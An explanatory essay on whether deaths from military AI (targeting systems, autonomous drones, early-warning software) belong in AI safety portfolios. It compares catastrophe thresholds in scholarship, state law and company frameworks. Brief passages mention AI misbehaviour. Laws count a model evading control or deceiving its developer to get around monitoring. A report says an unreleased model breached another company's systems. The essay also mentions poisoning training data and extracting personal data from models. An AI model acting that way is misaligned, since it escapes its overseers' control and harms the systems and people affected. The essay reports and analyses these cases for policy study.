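# Military AI and mass-casualty harms short of existential risk: do they belong in AI safety portfolios?

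## Military AI, AI safety funding and the question between them

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces, from planning supply routes to guiding weapons. AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of its funders care most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Military AI could do great damage well short of that. A mistaken strike might kill dozens of people, and a long campaign might kill millions. AI safety funders and researchers disagree about whether preventing such mass-casualty harms is part of their work.

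Military spending on AI is growing fast. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, cites an estimate that it doubled worldwide from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast that it will reach $38.8 billion in 2028.

### Kinds of military AI

One early military use of AI was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, logistics software that the United States developed in the late 1980s to work out how best to move troops and supplies. The use of AI in intelligence analysis advanced greatly in 2017, when the Pentagon launched Project Maven with Google. Maven used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to find and classify possible targets in more battlefield data than any team of analysts could get through. The data company Palantir later took over the project.

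Decision-support systems go a step beyond recognising targets by proposing targets or courses of action, which a human then approves or rejects. Well-known examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage.

An autonomous weapon needs no such approval. Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. A drone that searches an area for tanks and dives on any it finds would qualify. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that such weapons are appealing because they could keep working where an enemy has cut their communications.

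Accounts differ on how far these weapons have spread. The Congress analysts wrote in March 2026 that the weapons were not yet in widespread development, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote in AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* that no one was currently using fully autonomous AI weapons. But in *What happens when war gets automated?*, Matt Lerner, research director of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes "slaughterbots", small drones that hunt people, as a regular feature of the fighting in Ukraine. He also mentions early reports of a drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires. Part of this disagreement is probably about definitions. A drone is not autonomous in the sense given above if a pilot chooses the target and software steers only the last stretch of the flight, even if it looks autonomous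 from the ground.

Early-warning software sifts satellite and radar data for signs of an attack, such as a missile launch, and alerts commanders. It doesn't fire weapons, but a false alarm could do more harm than any single drone if those commanders control nuclear weapons. In *AI in military decision-making*, a chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation's yearly review of catastrophic risks, Garcia (2025) ranks the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term danger in the field.

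General-purpose models are now used across these categories. The AI company Anthropic has said that US national security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put such a model inside an autonomous weapon. The overlap still matters to funders because AI safety researchers study these same models for other reasons.

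### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by how much a human takes part in their actions, and US military policy makes similar distinctions.

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. An example is a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to a target the operator picked. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Some defensive batteries work this way, shooting automatically at incoming rockets while the crew supervises. With the human out of the loop, the weapon acts without human input, like a drone that keeps hunting vehicles after jamming has broken its radio link.

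Whether a weapon has a human "in the loop" depends on which decision the loop covers. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a pilot who identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and launches a missile, which then flies to the area, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's final guidance.

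Human Rights Watch classifies some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the human's supervision is so limited. US policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can meet that requirement by assessing the battlefield and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone.

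Lawyers apply the same vocabulary to automated processes in general, as DiNapoli (2026) does in *The End of the Loop*, and it also applies to decision-support systems. An officer who approves each proposed strike is in the loop whether the check takes an hour or a few seconds. The label shows who acts last but doesn't measure how much that person knows or how carefully they look.

### AI safety portfolios and the three tests

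An AI safety portfolio is the set of grants, projects or research lines that a funder or organisation counts as AI safety work. A foundation's portfolio consists of the grants it makes from its own endowment or donors' money. A pooled fund's portfolio consists of projects that specialist staff choose to support with money from many donors. A research institute's portfolio is its research agenda, and the portfolio of an AI company's safety team is the tests it runs and the safeguards it builds.

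Funders already draw this boundary in different places. Founders Pledge set up a pooled fund for global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large loss of life across several world regions. Its AI remit covered both autonomous weapons and "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to change society as a whole. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022) lists both alongside great power war and nuclear war. A fund with a narrower remit might support only work on transformative AI.

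To choose among problems, many of these funders use three tests popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Importance is how large the problem is. Neglectedness is how little others already spend on it. Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it. A common way of combining them multiplies three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

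The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the middle terms cancel. Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 100,000 lives, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that every 10 per cent added to that budget would solve 0.1 per cent of the problem. An extra $1 million would then save 100 lives. If the world already spent $100 million a year, the same $1 million would increase the budget by only 1 per cent and would save about ten lives.

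Military AI could seem either crowded or neglected to a donor, depending on which part of the subject they look at. The billions that armed forces spend on AI do not count in this assessment, because they buy the systems rather than protection from them. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* argues that, within protective work, the largest campaigning organisations concentrate on humanitarian questions, while few people study strategic ones, such as how automation might start or widen a war, and those few have little funding.

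People also disagree about tractability. Weapons treaties need the consent of the states that want the weapons. But Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* suggests that military AI may be easier to make progress on than AI safety in general, because officials in Washington already see it as a matter of national security.

The tests rank problems but do not determine which budget a problem belongs to. A foundation could judge drone warfare important, neglected and tractable and still fund the work from a peace and security programme. Much of the dispute comes from confusing how a problem ranks with which budget should pay for it.

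### How the dispute arose

Human rights groups and diplomats were the first to take up the subject of military AI. In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, arguing that machines could not follow the laws of war and that leaders would start wars more easily if their own troops would not die in them. In 2014 states began to discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus.

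The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, pressed the issue of autonomous weapons among AI researchers and released a film about slaughterbots in 2017. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* records that some viewers called the film a distraction from what they saw as the real risk, an AI that improves itself without limit. Also in 2017, Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* urged fellow effective altruists not to put effort into the campaign for a ban.

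The institute's next step was the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, 2018), which has more than 5,200 signatories to date. They agreed that no one should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, and promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge gives two reasons, neither of which depends on human extinction. The moral reason is that a machine might kill with nobody culpable for the death, and the practical one is that the weapons would destabilise countries and could set off an arms race.

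That was a weakness with some effective altruists. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, said that parts of the movement seemed to doubt the importance of autonomous weapons, though he had not seen anyone argue the point in detail. Bogosian had done so in 2017. Aguirre responded largely by appealing to the doubters' own priorities. He argued that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing more powerful AI, and that the weapons could become weapons of mass destruction and cause wider wars.

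Founders Pledge took up the last of these themes in its 2022 report, which describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that could make great power conflict, nuclear war and accidents with advanced AI more likely. The organization disagreed with the campaigners about remedies, advising donors to pay for research on strategic risks and for confidence-building measures (voluntary steps between states that lower the chance of accidental war) rather than for a legally binding ban.

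Both camps have had more to argue about since then. Armed forces used AI to speed up targeting in the wars in Gaza and Iran. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to the US courts, where the company was seeking a rehearing in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 30 September the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the country's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

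### Four answers

The simplest position is exclusion, which leaves mass-casualty harms from military AI out of AI safety portfolios. People reach it through two arguments that do not fit together well. One, stated in Bogosian's title, is that there is nothing wrong with AI weapons as such. The other is that the harm may be terrible, but arms control and humanitarian organisations are better placed to deal with it, so the small number of people who work on losing control of advanced AI can continue that work.

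Under conditional inclusion, an AI safety portfolio covers military AI only where it raises existential risk. The threat multiplier argument supports this position, and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, files the whole subject under existential risk on its *Autonomous weapon* page. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk, though autonomous weapons could add to one. For a funder who accepts that conclusion, the decision depends on how much these weapons add and whether the same money would reduce existential risk more if spent elsewhere.

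Others would include these harms because the deaths matter whether or not anything worse follows. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, come close to this view. They observe that autonomous weapons have had less attention than superintelligent AI, although the danger requires fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. They are concerned more with political stability and open research than with how to divide a budget, so they provide only part of the case for inclusion. The case also needs a reason to spend on a more certain but smaller harm when the same money could go towards preventing extinction.

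The most far-reaching position would redefine AI safety to mean, first of all, protecting people from the harm AI does now. Killing in war would become the field's central concern, and speculation about extinction a peripheral one. Evidence about casualties can only partly settle whether this position is right, because it also rests on a claim about what "AI safety" should mean and who should decide.

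The positions can lead to different funding decisions. Suppose a decision-support system repeatedly mistakes civilians for fighters, and 5,000 of them die in a regional war that never comes close to involving a nuclear power. Under either exclusion or conditional inclusion, a project to fix that system stays out of the portfolio. A funder who includes such harms for their own sake would weigh the project against everything else on the list, and a funder who has redefined the field would start with it. Suppose instead that the software gives false warnings of nuclear attack and has so far killed no one. The project then qualifies under conditional inclusion, while a defender of exclusion might still send the applicant to a foundation that works on nuclear weapons.

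## How many deaths make a catastrophe

Scholars, legislators and AI companies have set thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, ranging from just over 50 casualties to 10 million deaths. Scholars wanted to define a field of study, legislators had to decide when a company must report to the state, and OpenAI had to decide which dangers to test its models for. Anyone who leaves military AI out of an AI safety portfolio because it kills too few people is relying on one of these thresholds, and the conclusion depends on which one they choose.

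### Definitions from research

Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, who edited an early book on global catastrophic risks, gave two reference points in their text on the Future of Humanity Institute's website for the book. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify as a global catastrophe. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region of the world escaped it. They left open how to classify disasters between these points, a thousandfold range in deaths.

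The gap makes little difference for many of the risks in this field, because the disasters that researchers have in mind would kill hundreds of millions. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, point out that military AI scenarios may instead involve hundreds of thousands of deaths, or a few million, with no clear reason to expect more. They therefore set a working threshold of one million deaths, while conceding that any figure is contestable. They define a global catastrophe as "an event or series of directly connected events" that kills at least that many people over a period of minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world.

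That definition requires geographic spread as well as a high death toll. A civil war that killed two million people inside one country would meet the death threshold but would not be widespread enough to qualify.

The definition of existential risk doesn't include a death toll. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom counts extinction and any other outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The test is whether humanity could recover, so he classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as an "endurable" risk, while adding that endurable does not mean acceptable or minor. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might be existential even if it killed far fewer people than such a war, which could kill tens of millions.

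### Definitions in law and company policy

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. This threshold is lower than its usual shorthand, "50 deaths", because 51 serious injuries would meet it even if nobody died.

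The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and harms to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which on its face covers lawful operations by the US armed forces but does not mention foreign armies.

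New York's equivalent, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally had a higher death threshold. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, put the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate copies California's definition almost word for word, including the list of causes and the exclusion for federal activity. The remaining differences are mostly procedural. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

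OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar. It uses "severe harm" for cases in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or in which economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. Severity is only one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely. There must also be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the model's relevant abilities. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or nothing feasible can stop it.

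Under these criteria, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Military use is not a tracked category, although the company mentions hacking of military systems as a danger under cybersecurity.

OpenAI also uses the lower legal threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with the new laws, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for handling what OpenAI considers the most serious risks. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise that framework. In September it was still using the framework to classify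 a new model, according to *Path to Astra*.

| Source | Term | People | Money | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (AGORA) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident with a listed cause |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident with a listed cause |
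| *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI) | Systemic risk | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | A single incident |
| *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | For close tracking, a new kind of harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied |
| Maas and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | At least 1 million dead | None given | An event or connected series, over minutes to several years, in several regions |
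| Bostrom and Cirkovic (Future of Humanity Institute) | Global catastrophic risk | 10 million dead qualifies, 10,000 does not | $10 trillion qualifies, $10 billion does not | Serious damage on a global scale |
| Bostrom | Existential risk | No number | None given | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential |

### Small numbers as warnings of large ones

AI safety policy thus already covers events that kill dozens or thousands of people. Anyone who wants to keep military harms out of an AI safety portfolio needs a reason beyond their not being existential, because a chemical attack that kills 60 people is not existential either, and both state laws cover it. A private funder is free to ignore California's definition of a catastrophe and pay only for work on existential risk, but must then apply the same rule to everything in the portfolio, including projects on small biological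 attacks and AI-run cybercrime.

Defenders of exclusion can reasonably reply that the low thresholds serve as a proxy for much larger harms. On this reading, legislators chose a small number because an incident that kills 60 people may reveal a model capability that would kill a million next time, when a report would come too late to help.

The wording of the laws gives this reading some support. California's legislature wrote that prompt reporting lets the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and New York's used almost the same words. The list of incidents that developers must report gives stronger support. They must report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or injury. They must also report a model that, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that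 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This second requirement would be odd if only casualties mattered.

OpenAI's tiers for biological risk follow a similar logic. A model reaches the lower tier if it can help people with basic training make known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the upper tier if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI warns that the spread of this upper-tier ability could cause millions of deaths. A small attack that depended on a model's help would be strong evidence that the lower tier had been reached, and a reason to worry about the upper one.

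But the proxy reading does not fit everything in the laws. Their findings refer to serious harms and catastrophic risks without mentioning extinction or any death toll larger than the threshold. A model that stole more than $1 billion without human supervision would meet the definition even if nobody died, and it is hard to see that loss only as a warning of something else. The threshold also fell in both states. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 dead or injured, and New York later lowered its figure from 100 to 50. Legislators probably chose a figure that seemed reasonable rather than working out from evidence how well small incidents predict large ones.

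Some funders also care about disasters short of extinction because a disaster can cause a worse future as well as warn of one. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, said a major reason for its interest in global catastrophic risks was that a severe enough catastrophe might push civilisation onto a worse long-term path. It contrasted this with the view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction. A war that killed several million people could matter a great deal on the first view and much less on the second. Neither view justifies a threshold of 50 deaths, since an event that small is very unlikely to change the course of civilisation by itself.

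The proxy reply is still the best defence of treating a small biological attack differently from a small military disaster. Under it, a harm of any size belongs in the portfolio if it reveals a danger that could grow. Some military harms would pass that test. If officers routinely approve whatever targets their software proposes, the resulting deaths are a warning about what might happen when similar software reports a missile launch.

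### Three test cases

Suppose first that a frontier model gives a small group expert help in releasing a bacterium, and 60 people die. Both state laws cover the case if the help made a material difference and the group could not easily have found the same information elsewhere. The death toll is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and every scholarly threshold. Most AI safety funders would probably still count work to prevent such an attack as AI safety, because the same kind of help with a more contagious germ could cause a pandemic.

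Now suppose a US headquarters uses a decision-support system built on a frontier model. The system marks a clinic as a barracks, an officer approves the strike, and 120 people die. That is twice the toll of the biological attack, yet the incident almost certainly falls outside both laws. The missile is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the model did not evade anyone's control, and a human made the final decision. If the officer only glanced at the screen, a lawyer might argue that the oversight was not meaningful. But the act would still have to be equivalent to murder or another listed crime, and a soldier's honest mistake about a target usually is not. If the strike was lawful, the exclusion for federal activity would also apply.

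The federal exclusion would not cover a foreign force, but a mistaken strike by that force would still lack a listed cause, so the case would still be left out. It would be left out for the same reason even if 1,200 people had died.

The hardest case is a three-year war in which AI-guided drones kill 300,000 soldiers, one at a time. That averages about 274 deaths a day, more than five times the legal threshold of 50. But each attack kills at most one person, so if each counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. Even if the deaths were counted together, the laws would probably not apply, because software small enough to run on a cheap drone is unlikely to be a frontier model, and killing an enemy soldier in combat is not normally murder.

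The war easily exceeds the death threshold in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it fits the company's other criteria badly. Armies could already kill 300,000 soldiers in three years before frontier AI existed, so the harm may not be net new. It also builds up slowly enough for governments to negotiate a ceasefire or for engineers to develop defences, although neither can reverse the deaths that have already occurred.

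The scholarly definitions fit the form of the war better, since Maas and colleagues allow for a series of connected events over several years. But the war's toll is less than a third of the million deaths they require. At the same rate, the fighting would take ten years to reach a million, which might be longer than "several years". The war may also fail to meet their geographic criterion. Bostrom and Cirkovic left open whether 300,000 deaths would count as a catastrophe.

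### Events, campaigns and technologies

The drone war scores so differently under these definitions largely because they count different things. SB 53 counts deaths in a single incident, for good practical reasons. A company can tell when an incident has happened, investigate it and report it within 15 days, but it could not sensibly do the same for a whole war, or know when the 15 days began. Counting by incident also prevents regulators from treating thousands of unrelated accidents as one catastrophe.

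A per-incident threshold has a weakness: someone has to decide where an incident ends, and SB 53 does not define "single incident". If 60 drones attack one base in a night and each kills one soldier, a court could count 60 incidents or one, though the death toll is the same. A rule that excludes 300,000 deaths because they happened separately may work for reporting, but it is a poor measure of how much a war matters.

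Counting by campaign deals with that problem. The deaths in a war result from the decisions of a few governments, and often from the same software, so it makes sense to add them together. However, a campaign count requires an estimate of how many people would have died without AI, which is much harder to make than a count of the dead. Some of the 300,000 would have died without AI, even if AI-guided drones killed them all. If artillery and human-piloted drones would have killed 240,000 soldiers in the same war, AI added 60,000 deaths, or 20,000 a year. But if the alternative was heavier shelling that would have killed more than 300,000, AI saved lives on balance.

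The third option is to count every death from a technology across all the wars in which armies use it. This captures harms that can't be seen in any single war, such as when a cheap weapon makes a dozen small conflicts each a little deadlier. But this test is too easy to meet, since rifles and machetes would pass any threshold in the table given enough decades. A technology's total means little unless it is given for a set period, such as deaths per year, and compared with that of the weapons it replaced.

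The right unit depends on what a project would change. A team that investigates failures in a targeting system needs to study incidents. A group that tries to limit the use of drones in one war should estimate the deaths drones add in that war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have to make their case about the technology, since a treaty would apply to future wars.

A funder can use these estimates without deciding whether the result is a catastrophe. A threshold suits a legal duty, because a company needs to know whether it must file a report, but it is a poor way to set a budget. A funder who supported only work on disasters with at least a million deaths would give no weight to a war that killed 990,000 people and full weight to one that killed a million. In the example above, where AI adds 20,000 deaths a year, a project that cut the added toll by 1 per cent would save 200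 lives a year. The funder could compare that figure, and the project's cost, with other uses of the money.

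## What counts as AI safety, and why military systems are often exempt

Researchers define AI safety by death toll, by what causes a harm, or by what kind of AI is involved. A mistaken strike that kills 80 people may be too small to count under the first definition, a clear case under the second, and excluded under the third because of the type of software used. The lawmakers, treaty drafters and scientists who exempt military systems from AI rules and reports mostly do so for reasons unrelated to the size of the harm.

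### Severity, cause and kind of system

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use "Catastrophic Conception" for the view that AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophic harms from future systems. They argue that many researchers would accept a broader definition if asked, but speak and act as if this narrower one were true. One of their examples is a 2024 study of the field by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which describes practitioners as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Because this conception is limited to future systems, it excludes deaths from a targeting system already in service, however many there are.

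Definitions by cause look at how the harm comes about. Four causes matter for military AI:

- Loss of control: an AI system acts outside anyone's control, and nobody has a clear way to regain it.
- Accident: the system fails at the task its users gave it.
- Misuse: the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something criminal.
- Lawful use as intended: the system works, its user breaks no law, and people still die.

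Dario Amodei and colleagues, whose 2016 paper set much of the field's early technical agenda, wrote of "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. Their wording covers accidents and loss of control but not misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dealt with deliberate attacks. It set aside conflicts "spiraling out of control due to the use of ever-faster autonomous weapons" because they could start without anyone acting maliciously, though it called these threats "real, important, and urgent". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) combines the two approaches, sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which come from widespread use of AI across society. The systemic risks it covers are to jobs and human autonomy, so an army's lawful use of a weapon that works has no obvious place in its scheme.

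The same report also limits the field to general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and excludes "narrow" AI, such as a program that only detects tanks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a definition they call the Safety Conception, which has none of these limits. On this view, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They explicitly count state warfare among those harms.

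*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists many systems that people call "military AI" and urges researchers and policymakers to specify which ones they mean, because the benefits and risks differ between them.

### Four cases

In the first of four hypothetical cases, a targeting model labels a school as a command post, and the strike kills 80 people. This could easily happen. A strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, although AI's role in it is disputed. In the second case, a drone finds and hits a crowded market, as its commander intended, in violation of the laws of war. In the third, the same type of drone lawfully destroys a tank and kills its crew of three. In the fourth, a military headquarters uses a chatbot to plan an offensive.

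| Case | Catastrophic harms only | Accidents and loss of control | Misuse | General-purpose AI only | Harm from any AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mistakes a school for a command post | No | Yes | No | Only if it is built on a general-purpose model | Yes |
| Drone works as designed in an unlawful attack | No | No | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Drone works as designed in a lawful attack | No | No | No | Usually not | Yes, if lawful killing is a harm to prevent |
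| Chatbot plans an offensive | Only if the war could become a catastrophe | If the chatbot makes errors or escapes control | If the offensive is unlawful | Yes | Yes, if the plan contributes to harm |

The school is the clearest case for anyone who defines AI safety by cause, because the software failed at its task. For those who define it by severity, the school would count only if the death toll were much higher or the threshold were low, like the one in California's SB 53.

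The drone in the market attack had no technical fault. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, stresses that reliability is not the same as safety. A drone that never misses is more dangerous to anyone a commander wrongly decides to kill. The attack counts as misuse only if the definition covers misuse by states. The scope of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is wide enough, since it includes any organisation that deploys AI to undermine the security of others. Read literally, it would also include the lawful attack on the tank, because it doesn't depend on whether an attack is legal.

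The tank crew case is difficult for the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that AI safety work usually assumes that the outcome it tries to prevent is harmful. The strike certainly harms the crew, but someone who believes that the drone's owner is fighting off an invasion may think that preventing the strike would do more harm than allowing it. A funder has to settle that moral question before applying the definition.

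For the chatbot, the answer depends on what goes wrong. If it invents an enemy position, the problem is unreliability. If officers accept its plan without checking it, the problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues discuss both problems, though not as military ones. If the plan is sound and the offensive lawful, any harm comes from the chatbot's intended use, as with the tank.

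### The safety-engineering critique

Some safety engineers, who work to prevent accidental deaths from aircraft, reactors and weapons, object to how the newer field of AI safety treats military systems. The AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, has made the fullest version of this objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, used to work on systems safety at OpenAI.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons has hidden how armies already use AI to watch people and choose targets. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The paper attributes such thresholds largely to fear that AI would help people make CBRN weapons. Almost no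 model exceeded the thresholds at the time, and developers could build equally capable models with less computing power. Armies could therefore use existing models without triggering any duty to report.

Their main evidence of present harm is Gaza, where they say three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, contributed to a large civilian death toll by making error-prone predictions from personal data. They treat these systems, which are not general-purpose models, as a precedent for how armies will use general-purpose models. They point to a proposal to use OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield, and to the contractor Primer, which advertised software for writing targeting reports from publicly available material.

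The paper's most distinctive argument is about personal data. Companies train general-purpose models on information about ordinary people, collected from the web or bought from data brokers. Attackers can extract some of this information by querying a model, and Khlaaf and colleagues find no method that reliably prevents it. A commercial model could therefore help an enemy identify and track people even if its developer had blocked every question about biological or chemical weapons. The researchers also warn that attackers could plant false or malicious examples in a model's web training data and so corrupt any military system built on that model. They want developers to keep personal data out of training sets, and armies to trace the data and labour behind every military model. They add that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models altogether.

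The paper's evidence that policy left out targeting is stronger than its explanation of why. Gospel and Lavender are not general-purpose models, so a rule for such models would have missed them whatever danger its drafters had in mind. The paper also calls the risk from chemical and biological weapons hypothetical, which is harder to defend now. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

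### Borrowed words

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its requirements.

Engineers call a system safe only for a particular use and setting, and relative to a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. The paper traces this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks, while elected bodies and regulators should decide which to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Engineers can then turn a tolerable risk into a requirement for equipment. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels". At the lowest level, a protective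 function may fail 1 to 10 of every 100 times it is needed, and at the highest, 1 to 10 of every 100,000 times.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety requirement set in advance. But Google DeepMind's safety framework, as Khlaaf and Myers West quote it, describes a robustness target "set based on a safety case", so the argument determines the standard it is supposed to meet. They also criticise companies for claiming that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. The meaning of "red-teaming" has shifted in a similar way, from staging a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its defenders notice and respond, as in cybersecurity, to what it usually means in AI, which is trying to get harmful outputs from a model.

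These changes matter in war because a general test cannot show that a model is fit to help choose targets. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and would not accept a test of vehicles in general. Yet according to the paper, Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. The paper warns that officials will take the term "safety case" to mean that a product has met military standards. It also objects that companies end up deciding how many deaths are acceptable, a complaint Khlaaf repeated to The Intercept in September 2026, according to the AI Now Institute.

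Other safety engineers support much of this diagnosis. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examined the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed and found that most focus on the moment of release, when a developer argues that a model is safe because tests have found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, the argument rests on careful engineering decisions throughout development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. But Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety, as a young field, intends to borrow these methods properly and has designed some rigorous tests, and they propose a way to repair its approach. Their findings support the claim that safety terms have lost much of their meaning, but give less support to the suggestion that companies weakened the terms to sell AI to armies. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that some of the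 weakening may be inadvertent.

An earlier post by the AI Now Institute called for a moratorium on the use of military AI until developers could provide enough assurance. It overstated its case by describing the AI safety conversation as "silent" on military AI, since the Future of Life Institute had campaigned on autonomous weapons for years and Founders Pledge had advised donors on them. The critique is still awkward for a funder who supports work on safety cases or testing for chatbots but refuses to consider the same work on targeting software. Safety engineering has covered weapons for decades, so people in AI safety who borrow its methods can't easily argue that weapons are a different subject.

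### Intended killing

Weapons are meant to kill people, which limits the comparison with aircraft and reactors. If a drone lawfully destroys a tank, the deaths are the purpose of the attack. The laws of war already govern whom an army may attack and how much harm to civilians it may risk, so on this view an AI safety researcher has nothing to correct.

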